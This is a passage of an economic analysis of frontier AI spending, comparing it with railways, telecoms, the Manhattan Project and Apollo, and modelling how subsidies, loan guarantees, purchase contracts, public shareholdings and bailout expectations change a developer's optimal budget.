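*Value creation from M&As* (Alexandridis, Antypas and Travlos, 2017) found that after 2009 buyers gained an average of $62 million when they announced deals of at least $500 million, an improvement of $325 million on earlier years. Deals paid for in shares no longer destroyed value. The average gain is small compared with the price of such deals, but it is enough to reject the idea that very large purchases are usually mistakes.

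The merger of AOL and Time Warner is the best-known failure. The ICMA Centre, the finance school where Alexandridis and Antypas did this research, lists it among the landmark deals that ended in large write-offs. The combined company reported a loss of almost $100 billion for 2002 but still owned a film studio, magazines and cable networks. A failed AI project, by contrast, might leave its owner with ageing chips and some half-empty buildings.

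### Railways and telecoms

The railway and telecoms booms resemble AI more closely than mergers or public programmes do, because private investors paid for new assets. In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, Tunguz compares booms and public programmes by their peak-year spending as a share of that year's GDP. This is a better test of willingness to spend than an inflation-adjusted total, because it compares the spending with what the country could afford at the time.

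By common estimates, railway building took about 6 percent of US GDP at its nineteenth-century peak and about 7 percent of British GDP in 1847. Both figures are rough, since historians had to reconstruct GDP for those years. US telecoms investment peaked at a little over 1 percent of GDP in 2000. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend between 2.2 and 2.3 percent of US GDP in 2026. Matching the American railways' peak share would take about $1.9 trillion a year.

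The 6 percent of GDP spent on railways was the result of separate decisions by many companies. Each raised money for its own lines, and some never built anything. In 1846 the British Parliament passed 272 acts for new railways with about 9,500 miles of proposed track, but companies never built about a third of the railways authorised in those years. Adding up announced plans therefore overstates what an industry will spend, and adding up AI developers' contracts for computing power probably does too.

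Railway investors also knew that trains worked, though they could misjudge passenger numbers, the cost of land or the number of rival lines. A developer of transformative AI takes similar commercial risks and may also fail to produce the system at all. The railways show that an economy can put 6 percent of its output into one kind of equipment, which helps in judging hyperscalers' plans, but they are weaker evidence of how much investors would stake on a technology that might not work.

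### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon, are the usual public precedents. Both began with real doubt about whether the technology would work. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for the US Congress, compares their costs.

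| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–46 | 1960–73 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Total cost as a share of one year's GDP | about 1 percent | about 2.3 percent |
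| The same share of US GDP in 2026 | about $330 billion | about $725 billion |

The first five rows are Stine's figures. The last two are total costs divided by average US GDP in the main years of spending. That average was about $210 billion for the Manhattan Project and $850 billion for Apollo.

Comparisons that adjust only for inflation make both programmes look much smaller. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* gives about $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo. Lightsource, a software vendor, uses $309 billion for Apollo and calculates that five hyperscalers now spend that much roughly every five months. But the US economy has grown much faster than prices since the 1960s. As a share of the economy, those companies' spending in 2026 equals a little over one whole fourteen-year Apollo programme, rather than the two and a half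 that adjusting only for inflation gives.

The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to what a legislature would knowingly approve. Its original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to Stine. Vannevar Bush, who directed US wartime research, guessed $400 million when President Roosevelt approved a larger effort, and the final cost was five times that, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*. Bush's guess was about a quarter of a percent of GDP in 1942, and the rest of the money was provided in secret, during a war, after the work had begun. Few members of Congress knew what the money was for. The Secretary of War discouraged questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially a "blank check".

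Apollo is better evidence because Congress voted on its budget in public. Congress approved the programme in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space, but spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing.

Stine adds a third case that has more in common with AI. After the 1973 oil crisis, the US government raised its spending on energy research, which peaked at only 0.1 percent of GDP and fell through most of the 1980s as oil became cheaper. Unlike the bomb and the Moon landing, which each had a single goal and one customer, the government, energy research had several, sometimes conflicting, goals, and its results had to sell on the open market. AI also has to sell to private customers, which might make a legislature less willing to fund it but makes a company more willing, because sales can repay the investment.

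### Why the published shares of GDP disagree

Cotra, whose 2020 forecast used both programmes, gave higher figures than Stine. Cotra put the Manhattan Project's cost over five years at about 1.7 percent of one year's GDP, and Apollo's over its four peak years at about 3.6 percent. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put peak spending at 0.4 percent of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8 percent for Apollo.

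Part of the disagreement comes from comparing total spending with peak annual spending. A programme can cost 1.7 percent of a year's GDP in total without taking more than 0.4 percent in any one year. But Stine's total of $2.2 billion is only about 1 percent of a year's GDP, so Cotra's figure for the Manhattan Project still looks too high.

The figures for Apollo differ partly because some include the rest of NASA. Berg and Ho's 0.8 percent is for the whole agency, which spent close to $6 billion in 1966. Apollo alone spent $3.0 billion that year, which gives Stine's 0.4 percent. Estimates of Apollo's total cost also vary, and NASA has published both $19.4 billion and $25.4 billion. Stine thinks the higher figure probably includes related missions such as the Skylab space station.

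None of these definitions gives 3.6 percent in four years. Four years of spending at Apollo's peak rate would total 1.6 percent of a year's GDP, and four years at the whole agency's peak rate would total 3.2 percent. Even the $25.4 billion, spent over more than a decade, is about 3 percent. Cotra's figure is probably more than twice the true cost of Apollo's four peak years.

### The ceiling of 1 percent of GDP

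Cotra used these precedents to assume that a single training run could cost at most about 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. Once spending reached that ceiling, it would grow only as fast as that economy, or about 3 percent a year. The ceiling is now about $315 billion, and Cotra forecast that the largest run in 2040 would still cost only about $100 billion.

The ceiling of 1 percent of GDP is higher than a comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo suggests, because it covers only the final training run, while their figures cover whole programmes. If a project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, the ratio Cotra uses, a $315 billion run would imply a project costing $630 billion to $3.15 trillion, or 2 to 10 percent of a year's GDP. Only the bottom of that range is comparable to Apollo. A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, at about $330 billion, would leave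 $33–165 billion for the final run.

One objection is that multinational companies depend on the world economy, so the ceiling should be 1 percent of world output, or $1.2 trillion. Cotra replies that coordination is weaker across the world. The International Space Station gives this reply some support, since it took many governments decades and cost around $150 billion, a much smaller share of US GDP than Apollo cost. But a multinational company doesn't need governments to cooperate to spend what it earns abroad. If its own board makes the decision, the relevant limit is what the company can earn and raise, which neither national nor world GDP measures directly.

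Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, equal to 0.7 percent of US GDP. This weakens another objection, which is that 1 percent of GDP is too much for any one company to spend unless wealth becomes extremely concentrated.

The precedents also come from programmes that earned almost nothing. Taxpayers covered the whole cost of Apollo, so it competed with every other use of public money. An AI developer can use revenue from one system to pay for part of the next. If AI made the economy grow faster, a spending ceiling set as a share of GDP would also rise.

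Finally, a limit expressed as a share of GDP applies to spending rather than computing power. The chipmaker Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue as gross margin. A buyer that could buy chips at close to production cost, as a government might in an emergency, would get about four times as many for the same money.

### Comparing 2026 with the precedents

Estimates of AI spending in 2026 have risen quickly. Lightsource cites a Reuters report that analysts' consensus for the five largest US companies rose by about half in six months, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. *After the AI Crash* (2026) gave about $700 billion for the same five in March, and by August the forecasts had reached nearly $800 billion. January's figure would therefore have been a poor upper limit.

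The table uses comparable figures, given as shares of US GDP in a single year, except for the training run, which is a one-off cost. Many comparisons with the Manhattan Project instead set a whole industry's spending against the cost of one programme.

| What is compared | Precedent or forecast | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An industry | Telecoms, just over 1 percent; US railways, about 6 percent | Four hyperscalers, 2.2–2.3 percent |
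| One programme or company | Manhattan and Apollo, 0.4 percent each; all of NASA, 0.8 percent | Amazon's capex, 0.7 percent; OpenAI's compute, 0.16 percent |
| One training run | Cotra's ceiling, 1 percent | A run costing $0.5–1 billion, 0.002–0.003 percent |

Amazon's budget is a better guide than any merger to how much a single board will commit to new assets, because most of the money comes from the company's own operations and none of it buys an existing business. But Amazon can also use the data centres for its cloud customers, and about a third of its capex goes to warehouses and other businesses. OpenAI's $50 billion is closer to an investment in AI alone, and it would have to be about two and a half times as large to match the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

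*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes almost $1 trillion of worldwide data-centre spending as having the single goal of building transformative AI. This overstates spending on development, because probably less than 30 percent of the world's AI computing power was going into frontier models at the end of 2025. Thirty percent of $1 trillion would be about 1 percent of US GDP, which is too high because many data centres do no AI work. Thirty percent of the $479 billion that TrendForce expects the world to spend on AI servers would be just under 0.5 percent of US GDP, but this leaves out buildings and power. Spending on frontier AI development is therefore between slightly more than Apollo's peak share of US GDP and two and a half times that share, and it is divided among several rival companies.

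Single training runs still cost hundreds of times less than Cotra's ceiling. If the largest run cost $500 million in mid-2026 and the cost doubled every year, it would reach $315 billion in late 2035. But the hardware for such a run would cost far more than the run itself. Berg and Ho, who studied what a US national project could achieve, consider spending $244 billion, or 0.8 percent of GDP, a year for three years. About 80 percent of the total, or $586 billion, would buy hardware. A 100-day run on all of it would use about 300 times as much computation as Grok 3, the largest model when they wrote. A second estimate, based on Nvidia's projected sales, is higher, and they settle on about 500 times as much as Grok 3.

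If that hardware lasts four years, a 100-day run accounts for only $40 billion of its cost, an eighth of Cotra's $315 billion ceiling. To reach that ceiling in a 100-day run, the developer would have to use $4.6 trillion of hardware. By the end of 2027 the five largest US companies will own about $1.67 trillion of equipment of every kind, so even a 100-day run on all of it would cost only about $114 billion.

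A longer run would need less hardware, and $1.26 trillion would be enough if it lasted a year. But Hadshar reports that participants in the 2022 tournament generally agreed it is unwise to run one experiment for more than a few months. Some also expected AI systems to become more modular, which would keep single experiments small even if total spending rose drastically. Consistent with that expectation, final runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research budget in 2024. The cost of a single run may therefore stay far below 1 percent of GDP even if a developer's whole budget exceeds that level.

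## How public money and guarantees change the developer's calculation

The Manhattan Project and Apollo were wholly public, but a state can also pay part of the cost of a private project, or promise to pay if certain things happen. The effect of this support on a developer's budget depends on which part of the developer's calculation it changes.

| Instrument | What it changes for the developer |
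|---|---|
| Grants, tax credits and tax write-offs | The cost of each dollar of spending |
| Public loans and loan guarantees | The interest rate, the amount it can borrow and the loss if it fails |
| Purchase contracts | The prize |
| Public land, power and permits | Delays and shortages |
| Public shareholdings | Cash in hand, in exchange for part of the gain |
| Conditions, bans and the threat of seizure | The prize again, but downwards |

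The next table applies three kinds of help to the running example. It uses the original $1 trillion prize and a $200 billion prize, at which a developer without help should spend nothing.

| Help | Best budget, $1 trillion prize | Average cost to the state | Best budget, $200 billion prize | Average cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $322 billion | zero | zero | zero |
| 25 percent subsidy | $379 billion | $95 billion | $58 billion | $14 billion |
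| Half the loss if the project fails | $311 billion | $33 billion | $60 billion | $22 billion |
| Purchase promise worth $200 billion on success | $358 billion | $167 billion | $139 billion | $100 billion |

### Subsidies and tax write-offs

If the state pays 25 cents of every dollar, the developer should keep spending until the next dollar adds only 75 cents to its expected winnings. The best budget becomes K × ln(R ÷ 0.75K), or $379 billion, and the chance of success rises from 80 to 85 percent. The state pays $95 billion for $57 billion of extra spending, because it also pays a quarter of the $322 billion the developer would have spent anyway. The developer's own spending falls to $285 billion and its expected gain rises by $87 billion, so most of the public money ends up with its shareholders.

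With a $200 billion prize, the first percentage point of success is worth $2 billion to the developer and costs it the same amount, so without a subsidy it has no reason to invest. The subsidy cuts that cost to $1.5 billion. The developer should now spend $58 billion, including $43 billion of its own, for a 25 percent chance of success. The subsidy adds about as much spending as before, but here none of it pays for spending that would have happened anyway. Each dollar of subsidy therefore adds the most spending where the developer would capture little of the value. A government seldom knows what a company would have spent without help, so economists have tried to measure it from past programmes.

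A subsidy has a different effect when developers compete. In the winner-takes-all contest between two developers, each spends $250 billion without a subsidy. If the state covers 25 percent of both developers' spending, each budget rises to $333 billion, of which the developer still pays $250 billion. The state spends $167 billion in total, and neither developer's chance of winning changes.

The largest US subsidy for AI equipment is a tax deduction. In July 2025 President Trump signed a law that permanently lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment, including servers, in the year they start using it. For each $100 billion of servers, a profitable company that would otherwise have spread the deduction over five years pays $16.8 billion less tax in the first year, at the 21 percent corporate rate, and more tax in the following four. At a 10 percent discount rate, the delay is worth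 about 3.5 percent of the purchase price. In the running example, a 3.5 percent subsidy would add only $7 billion to the best budget. The deduction is more useful as a source of cash, but a developer with no taxable profit can't use it immediately. If the developer rents its equipment, it may still benefit through lower rent when its landlord can use the deduction.

In a letter to the White House on 27 October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), proposed a much larger subsidy, which would extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and parts for the electricity grid. The credit is worth 35 percent of qualifying spending, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). If half of project spending qualified, the credit would raise the best budget in the running example to $360 billion and cost the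 state $63 billion. If half of the $740 billion that the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 qualified, the credit would cost about $130 billion a year, mostly for data centres that the companies are already building.

### Guarantees against loss

When the prize is $1 trillion, a state guarantee covering half the developer's loss on failure lowers its best budget from $322 billion to $311 billion. At $322 billion, the project has a 20 percent chance of failure. If the developer spent another $1 billion, the state would refund half of it on failure, which is worth $100 million on average. But the extra spending would also lower the chance of failure by 0.1 percentage points, making the developer less likely to collect the $161 billion refund on the rest of its budget. This reduces the average refund by $161 million, which outweighs the $100 million gain.

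A developer that has spent nothing has no refund on earlier spending to lose, so a guarantee makes its first dollars cheaper. The best budget for a $200 billion prize therefore rises from zero to $60 billion. With the running example's curve, this guarantee raises any best budget below $200 billion and lowers any above it.

These figures assume that the developer can raise as much money as it wants. A loan guarantee, which is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower can't, matters most when the developer can't raise enough. If lenders' doubts limited the developer to $100 billion, a guarantee that let it borrow the remaining $222 billion could raise its expected gain from $293 billion to as much as $478 billion, before interest.

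A loan guarantee has an expected cost to the state, even though the state pays nothing when it signs. In the earlier example of a three-year loan of $100 billion to buy chips, the lender charges about 11 percent, so the developer owes $137 billion at the end. With a full state guarantee, the lender would accept 5 percent and the developer would owe $116 billion. But the project has a one-in-five chance of failing, and the state would then have to pay the lender the $86 billion that selling the chips didn't cover. The state's expected loss is therefore $17 billion, the same amount the developer saves on average. If the state charged a fee to cover that loss, the guarantee would help only developers whose chances lenders had underestimated, or who couldn't borrow at any rate.

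### Promises to buy

A purchase contract pays only if the developer delivers. If the contract would bring the developer $200 billion of profit, the prize rises to $1.2 trillion and the best budget grows by $36 billion. The larger budget raises the chance of success from 80 percent to 83 percent, so the state would mostly be rewarding a success that would have happened anyway.

When the prize is $200 billion, the same purchase promise doubles it and raises the chance of success from zero to 50 percent, at an average cost to the state of $100 billion. A 50 percent subsidy would produce the same budget and the same chance for $69 billion. The promise costs more because the state pays as much for the first percentage points of that chance, which are cheap to achieve, as for the last. But with the promise, the state gets the system's services for its money, doesn't have to audit the developer's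 spending, and pays nothing for a project that was hopeless from the start.

US defence contracts for frontier AI have been tiny by comparison. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if all $200 million were profit, it would add only $40 million to the best budget in the running example. OpenAI plans to spend $200 million on compute roughly every day and a half in 2026. A contract of this size can't finance a data centre, though it may help a developer win other government customers.

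The Pentagon has made a stronger promise to MP Materials, a US producer of rare earths. In July 2025 it guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years and agreed to buy shares in it. An AI developer with a similar promise could borrow against the guaranteed sales.

### Land, power and permits

A one-gigawatt data centre that waits six months for a grid connection loses up to $6.4 billion, or 17 percent of its $38 billion construction cost. A public site that already has power could therefore be worth as much to the developer as a grant covering 17 percent of construction costs. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Private companies are expected to pay for construction. The same month, the president signed an executive order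 directing federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres.

If such measures cut the cost of any given chance of success by 10 percent, K would fall to $180 billion, the best budget would fall to $309 billion, and the developer's expected gain would rise by $33 billion. A 10 percent subsidy would leave the developer in the same position but cost taxpayers $34 billion. Faster permits can also cause harm, such as pollution that a longer review would have prevented.

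Federal land solves only part of the problem, because a site still cannot open without transformers and other critical electrical equipment. In his letter, Lehane reports waits of more than two years for such equipment. He therefore also asks for grants, loans and guarantees for its manufacturers, and for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, about twice the 51 gigawatts the United States added in 2024.

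### Public ownership and the Intel deal

A public shareholding needn't change the best budget, even if the state pays nothing for it, because an owner of 10 percent of the company bears 10 percent of the costs and receives 10 percent of the winnings. In the running example, a 10 percent state holding reduces the other shareholders' expected gain from $478 billion to $430 billion, but that gain is still highest at a budget of $322 billion. The best budget falls if the state takes 10 percent of the prize and bears none of the cost, for example by demanding shares only after the project has succeeded. The developer's prize is then $900 billion and the best budget is $301 billion. If investors expected to lose half the prize this way, the best budget would be $183 billion.

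The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how a grant can turn into a shareholding. Intel had won grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chip factories, and under a defence programme called Secure Enclave. The company had received $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration put the rest on hold, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). In August the government agreed to release $8.9 billion in return for 433.3 million new shares. Intel announced these terms:

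- The price was $20.47 a share, below the market price, for a stake of 9.9 percent.
- The government has no seat on the board and, with limited exceptions, must vote as the board recommends.
- It can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share within five years, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business.
- It dropped its right to reclaim the earlier $2.2 billion or to share in the resulting profits.

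Trump said the United States had paid nothing for Intel shares worth about $11 billion. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee calls that claim "fantastical". The government did pay $8.9 billion, but it had already promised Intel that money without asking for shares.

Intel sold $11 billion of shares for $8.9 billion, so the deal looks poor for its existing shareholders even if refusing it would have lost the company all of the grants. The board must have seen some other benefit or feared some other harm. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a Commerce Department lawyer tells Intel's finance chief not to think of the offer as a negotiation. The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse but said refusal would have consequences he couldn't predict, and suggested that the administration's support could help Intel with customers. According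 to its minutes, the board found the proposed terms unattractive, but it approved the deal two days later.

Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued the board and the Commerce Department in March 2026, calling the deal extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement. A federal court in Delaware has set a hearing for 10 December 2026.

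Taxpayers have done well so far. In *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, Phillips (2026) valued the government's Intel stake at about $61 billion at its peak in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. By the end of that month it was worth close to $25 billion. An ordinary grant would have given the public none of that gain. But public shareholdings can lose money. In the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60 percent of the company and lost roughly $10 billion (Fortune, 2025).

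The administration has made about 30 such deals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, by a former senior Pentagon official, argues that most of the agencies involved have no clear authority from Congress to own shares. The official does not oppose the government owning shares in companies that matter for defence, but wants Congress to set rules against conflicts of interest and political favouritism.

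The US government could take stakes in AI developers next. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting in July 2026 that each leading AI company give the government 5 percent of its shares. At November valuations, a 5 percent stake would be worth about $75 billion in Anthropic and $63 billion in OpenAI. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half. In June, Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that there was no legal mechanism for such a stake. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that Trump answered "I might" when asked in the autumn about taking stakes in the two companies.

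A company might voluntarily give the state shares in exchange for protection. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Suppose a developer sees a 10 percent chance that the state will eventually take everything. Giving up 5 percent of its shares is worthwhile if that reduces the chance to below about 5 percent. The shares could also give the state a financial reason to protect the company from competitors, which would benefit its owners but hurt its customers.

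### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

In early November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a business conference that the US government could help attract investment in AI infrastructure by guaranteeing loans, according to The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly", Gizmodo reports. Within hours she withdrew the word "backstop", saying in a post quoted by ITPro that it had "muddied the point" that government and industry both had a part to play.

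Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He said that if the company made mistakes it couldn't fix, it should fail, and others would continue to serve customers. He also said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for building chip factories in the United States (Bajwa, 2025, *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*). OpenAI was then considering commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout the same day.

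Altman's statement is consistent with Lehane's letter, in which OpenAI asked for guarantees for manufacturers rather than for itself. A new chip factory would increase supply for every developer, while a guarantee on OpenAI's own debt would give it an advantage over its rivals. But OpenAI also asked in the letter for the 35 percent tax credit for data centres, so it did want public money for them.

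In a letter of 18 November, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the White House whether it had prepared any explicit or implicit backstop for AI companies. Warren supports tax credits and guarantees for critical industries in general, but she objected to leaving taxpayers with the risk while executives and investors took the gains. In a second letter, she asked OpenAI when it would seek or accept government support.

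A private company may provide the guarantee instead. In July 2026 Nvidia was reportedly in talks to guarantee $250 billion of debt for a ten-gigawatt OpenAI campus in Ohio (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). Nvidia would also finance $350 billion of chips. If the guarantee lowered the interest rate by three percentage points, it would save OpenAI $7.5 billion a year. The risk would fall on Nvidia's shareholders rather than taxpayers, at least at first. But like other suppliers that finance their customers, Nvidia might have to pay just when its own sales were falling.

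### Moral hazard and expected bailouts

People take more risk when somebody else bears part of the loss, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a developer can choose between two plans that each cost $100 billion. The careful plan has an 80 percent chance of bringing in $150 billion, for an average gain of $20 billion. The reckless plan has a 40 percent chance of bringing in $260 billion, for an average gain of $4 billion. If the state covers half the loss on failure, the developer's average gain becomes $30 billion from the careful plan and $34 billion from the reckless one. The guarantee therefore makes the reckless plan more profitable for the developer than the careful one, and choosing it triples the average cost to taxpayers, from $10 billion to $30 billion.

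A government can cause the same problem without signing anything. If lenders expect it to rescue companies that are too important to fail, they lend those companies more and charge them less. Companies then have a reason to become too important to fail. Warren suspects OpenAI of doing this deliberately by entangling itself with the government and the wider economy. OpenAI's contracts for computing power, worth up to $730 billion, would entangle it in much the same way even if no one intended it.

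Sacks answers that the United States has at least five major frontier developers and that if one fails, others will take its place. This argument works well if a company fails through its own mistakes, but less well if demand for AI disappoints and several companies get into trouble together. In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), the economists Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole showed that companies have a reason to take the same risks as one another, because a government is more likely to step in when many of them are failing.

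A promise never to rescue anyone is also hard to believe. It discourages risky borrowing before a crisis, but once the crisis has come, the borrowing has already happened and keeping the promise may only deepen the damage. Campaigners are trying to make the promise politically harder to break. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to reject public funds for the industry in advance and under any circumstances, but a later Congress could still approve them.

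A rescue doesn't have to protect the people who took the risk. General Motors' old shareholders lost their whole investment even though the government kept the factories open. If an AI developer failed, a new owner could likewise buy its data centres cheaply and keep them running. As long as shareholders and lenders expect to take the first losses, the prospect of such a rescue gives them little reason to be reckless.

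Lenders would have less need for a guarantee from a chipmaker if they were sure of a federal rescue, so Nvidia's talks with OpenAI are some evidence that they don't count on one. Nvidia's share price soared after Trump helped restore Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026. But Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reports warnings from Sanders and the economist Robert Reich that the episode could lead to a taxpayer bailout. The intervention restored an executive to his job rather than rescuing the company's finances, but it may have strengthened investors' belief that the president wants to protect AI shares.

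In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) use "bailout" for a bill they say is full of giveaways to the AI sector. Quicker permits may be a giveaway, but they lower costs whether or not a project succeeds, so unlike a guarantee, they don't reward failure.

Public support can be justified despite moral hazard. With a captured share of 1 percent, the developer in the running example would spend nothing on a system worth $20 trillion to the world, and the public might accept some waste to change that. But a guarantee is an expensive way to do it. Covering half the loss produces a budget of $60 billion at a public cost of $22 billion, while the 25 percent subsidy produces almost the same budget, $58 billion, for $14 billion. If the state gives a guarantee, it can limit the damage by covering only part of the debt, charging a fee and taking shares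 that gain value if the project succeeds.

### When the state is the risk

A government that buys from a developer can also exclude it. Anthropic sought assurances from the Pentagon that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which allows it to keep the company's products out of defence work. Anthropic could therefore lose more than its own contract, because other defence contractors may have to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

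The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the ruling as still in force in mid-November.

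That reasoning could apply to any developer that updates its models after selling them, so other companies have reason to worry too. Investors seem to have expected limited damage to Anthropic, since they valued it at nearly $1.5 trillion in November while the ruling stood. They may also have expected the company to win eventually.

Suppose such a ban permanently cost a developer 5 percent of a $1 trillion prize. The best budget would fall by only $10 billion, to $312 billion, but the expected gain would fall by $40 billion. The developer would hardly change its spending, but it should be willing to make concessions worth up to $40 billion to avoid the ban. The threat of a ban therefore gives the state much more influence over how a developer behaves than over how much it invests.

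It also makes the state's promises less valuable. Intel's grants stopped after the company had won them, and Anthropic was designated a risk after being a defence supplier. If a developer saw only an even chance that the government would honour a $200 billion purchase promise, the promise would add $19 billion to its best budget instead of $36 billion.

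## Whether public money adds to private spending or replaces it

Suppose a developer plans to spend $100 billion and the state gives it $10 billion. If the developer adds the grant to its own budget, total spending rises to $110 billion. If it uses the grant for work it would have done anyway, total spending stays at $100 billion and its shareholders are $10 billion better off. Economists call this crowding out, because public money has caused private spending to fall. The grant could also increase private spending, which is called crowding in, for example by paying for a test that persuades investors to put in another $20 billion.

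Other companies' spending matters too. If the developer uses its grant to hire researchers away from a rival, its own work expands while the rival's shrinks, and the main result may be higher salaries.

Agencies tend to choose companies that were already doing well, so comparing grant winners with other companies can't settle whether public money adds to private spending or replaces it. The better studies therefore use public money that arrived for reasons unrelated to the recipient's prospects.

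### Grants to small companies

Much of the evidence comes from the US Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which requires federal agencies to set aside part of their research budgets for small companies. In recent years a company could win a first grant of about $150,000 to test an idea, then apply for about $1 million to develop it.

Wallsten's *The R&D Boondoggle* covers 513 companies that applied for the larger SBIR grants between 1990 and 1992. Agencies had to spend their whole SBIR budgets, so a company had a better chance of winning if its field belonged to an agency with a large budget, regardless of the quality of its research. Wallsten used those budgets to separate the effect of winning from the quality of the winners. Each grant of about $500,000 reduced the company's own research spending by about $530,000. The grants had no measurable effect on employment.

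The spending result comes from only 81 observations, because only publicly traded companies had to disclose their research spending. The 95 percent interval implied by Wallsten's figures runs from about $80,000 to $980,000, so the true effect could range from a small cut in a company's own research spending to a cut of almost two dollars for each dollar received. The method may also have exaggerated the effect, because companies that could apply to the Pentagon, which had a large SBIR budget, had other reasons to cut research as the Cold War ended.

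Wallsten's explanation for the displacement is still convincing. Under the programme's rules, officials were to choose proposals with commercial promise, as a private investor would. They also had little reason to take risks, because evaluators judged the programme by how many of its projects reached the market. Wallsten recommended comparing winners with applicants that narrowly missed out.

*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) compares companies that narrowly won US Department of Energy grants with companies that narrowly missed them. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office then set the cut-off. Competitions had about ten applicants and fewer than two winners on average. Companies just above and just below the cut-off should be similar, so later differences between them probably come from the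 grant. A first grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of receiving venture capital from 10 to 19 percent, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52 to 63 percent.

One winner, Oscilla Power, used its 2011 grant to test a generator driven by ocean waves, and raised $1.6 million from investors six months later. If every venture investment were that size, a nine-percentage-point increase in the chance of raising venture capital would add an average of $144,000 per grant, or roughly one private dollar for each public dollar. But some of that money might otherwise have gone to other energy companies, and Howell did not try to measure how much.

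Howell's *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019) covered more than 4,500 applicants and found that a first grant left companies with about 19 percent more employees and 15 percent more revenue than they would otherwise have had. The effects were larger for young companies. Each earlier SBIR award reduced the effect on patents by 20 percent, and in Wallsten's sample, 61 of the 513 companies had each received more than ten awards in three years.

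The $1 million grants achieved much less, producing some additional patents but no measurable effect on employment or revenue. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, in which Howell summarises this research, attributes this partly to the larger grants going to a weaker group of companies. Almost 40 percent of companies that won a first grant never applied for the second, and these were disproportionately the ones that had attracted venture capital. The rules discouraged them by requiring applicants to keep the same business strategy and by excluding companies majority-owned by investors.

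Wallsten and Howell disagree less than their headline results suggest. Wallsten's spending estimate covers larger grants to publicly traded companies, which had other ways to raise money. Howell's strongest results are for small first grants to young companies. Howell also concludes that awards seem to replace private money at larger companies that win often.

Grants seem to help companies through the money itself, rather than by showing investors that experts approve of the company. Santoleri et al. studied a European programme that gave some companies money and others only a quality stamp, and those that received only the stamp did no better afterwards. Howell found that officials' rankings did not predict which companies would succeed, which leaves investors little reason to treat a grant as a sign of quality.

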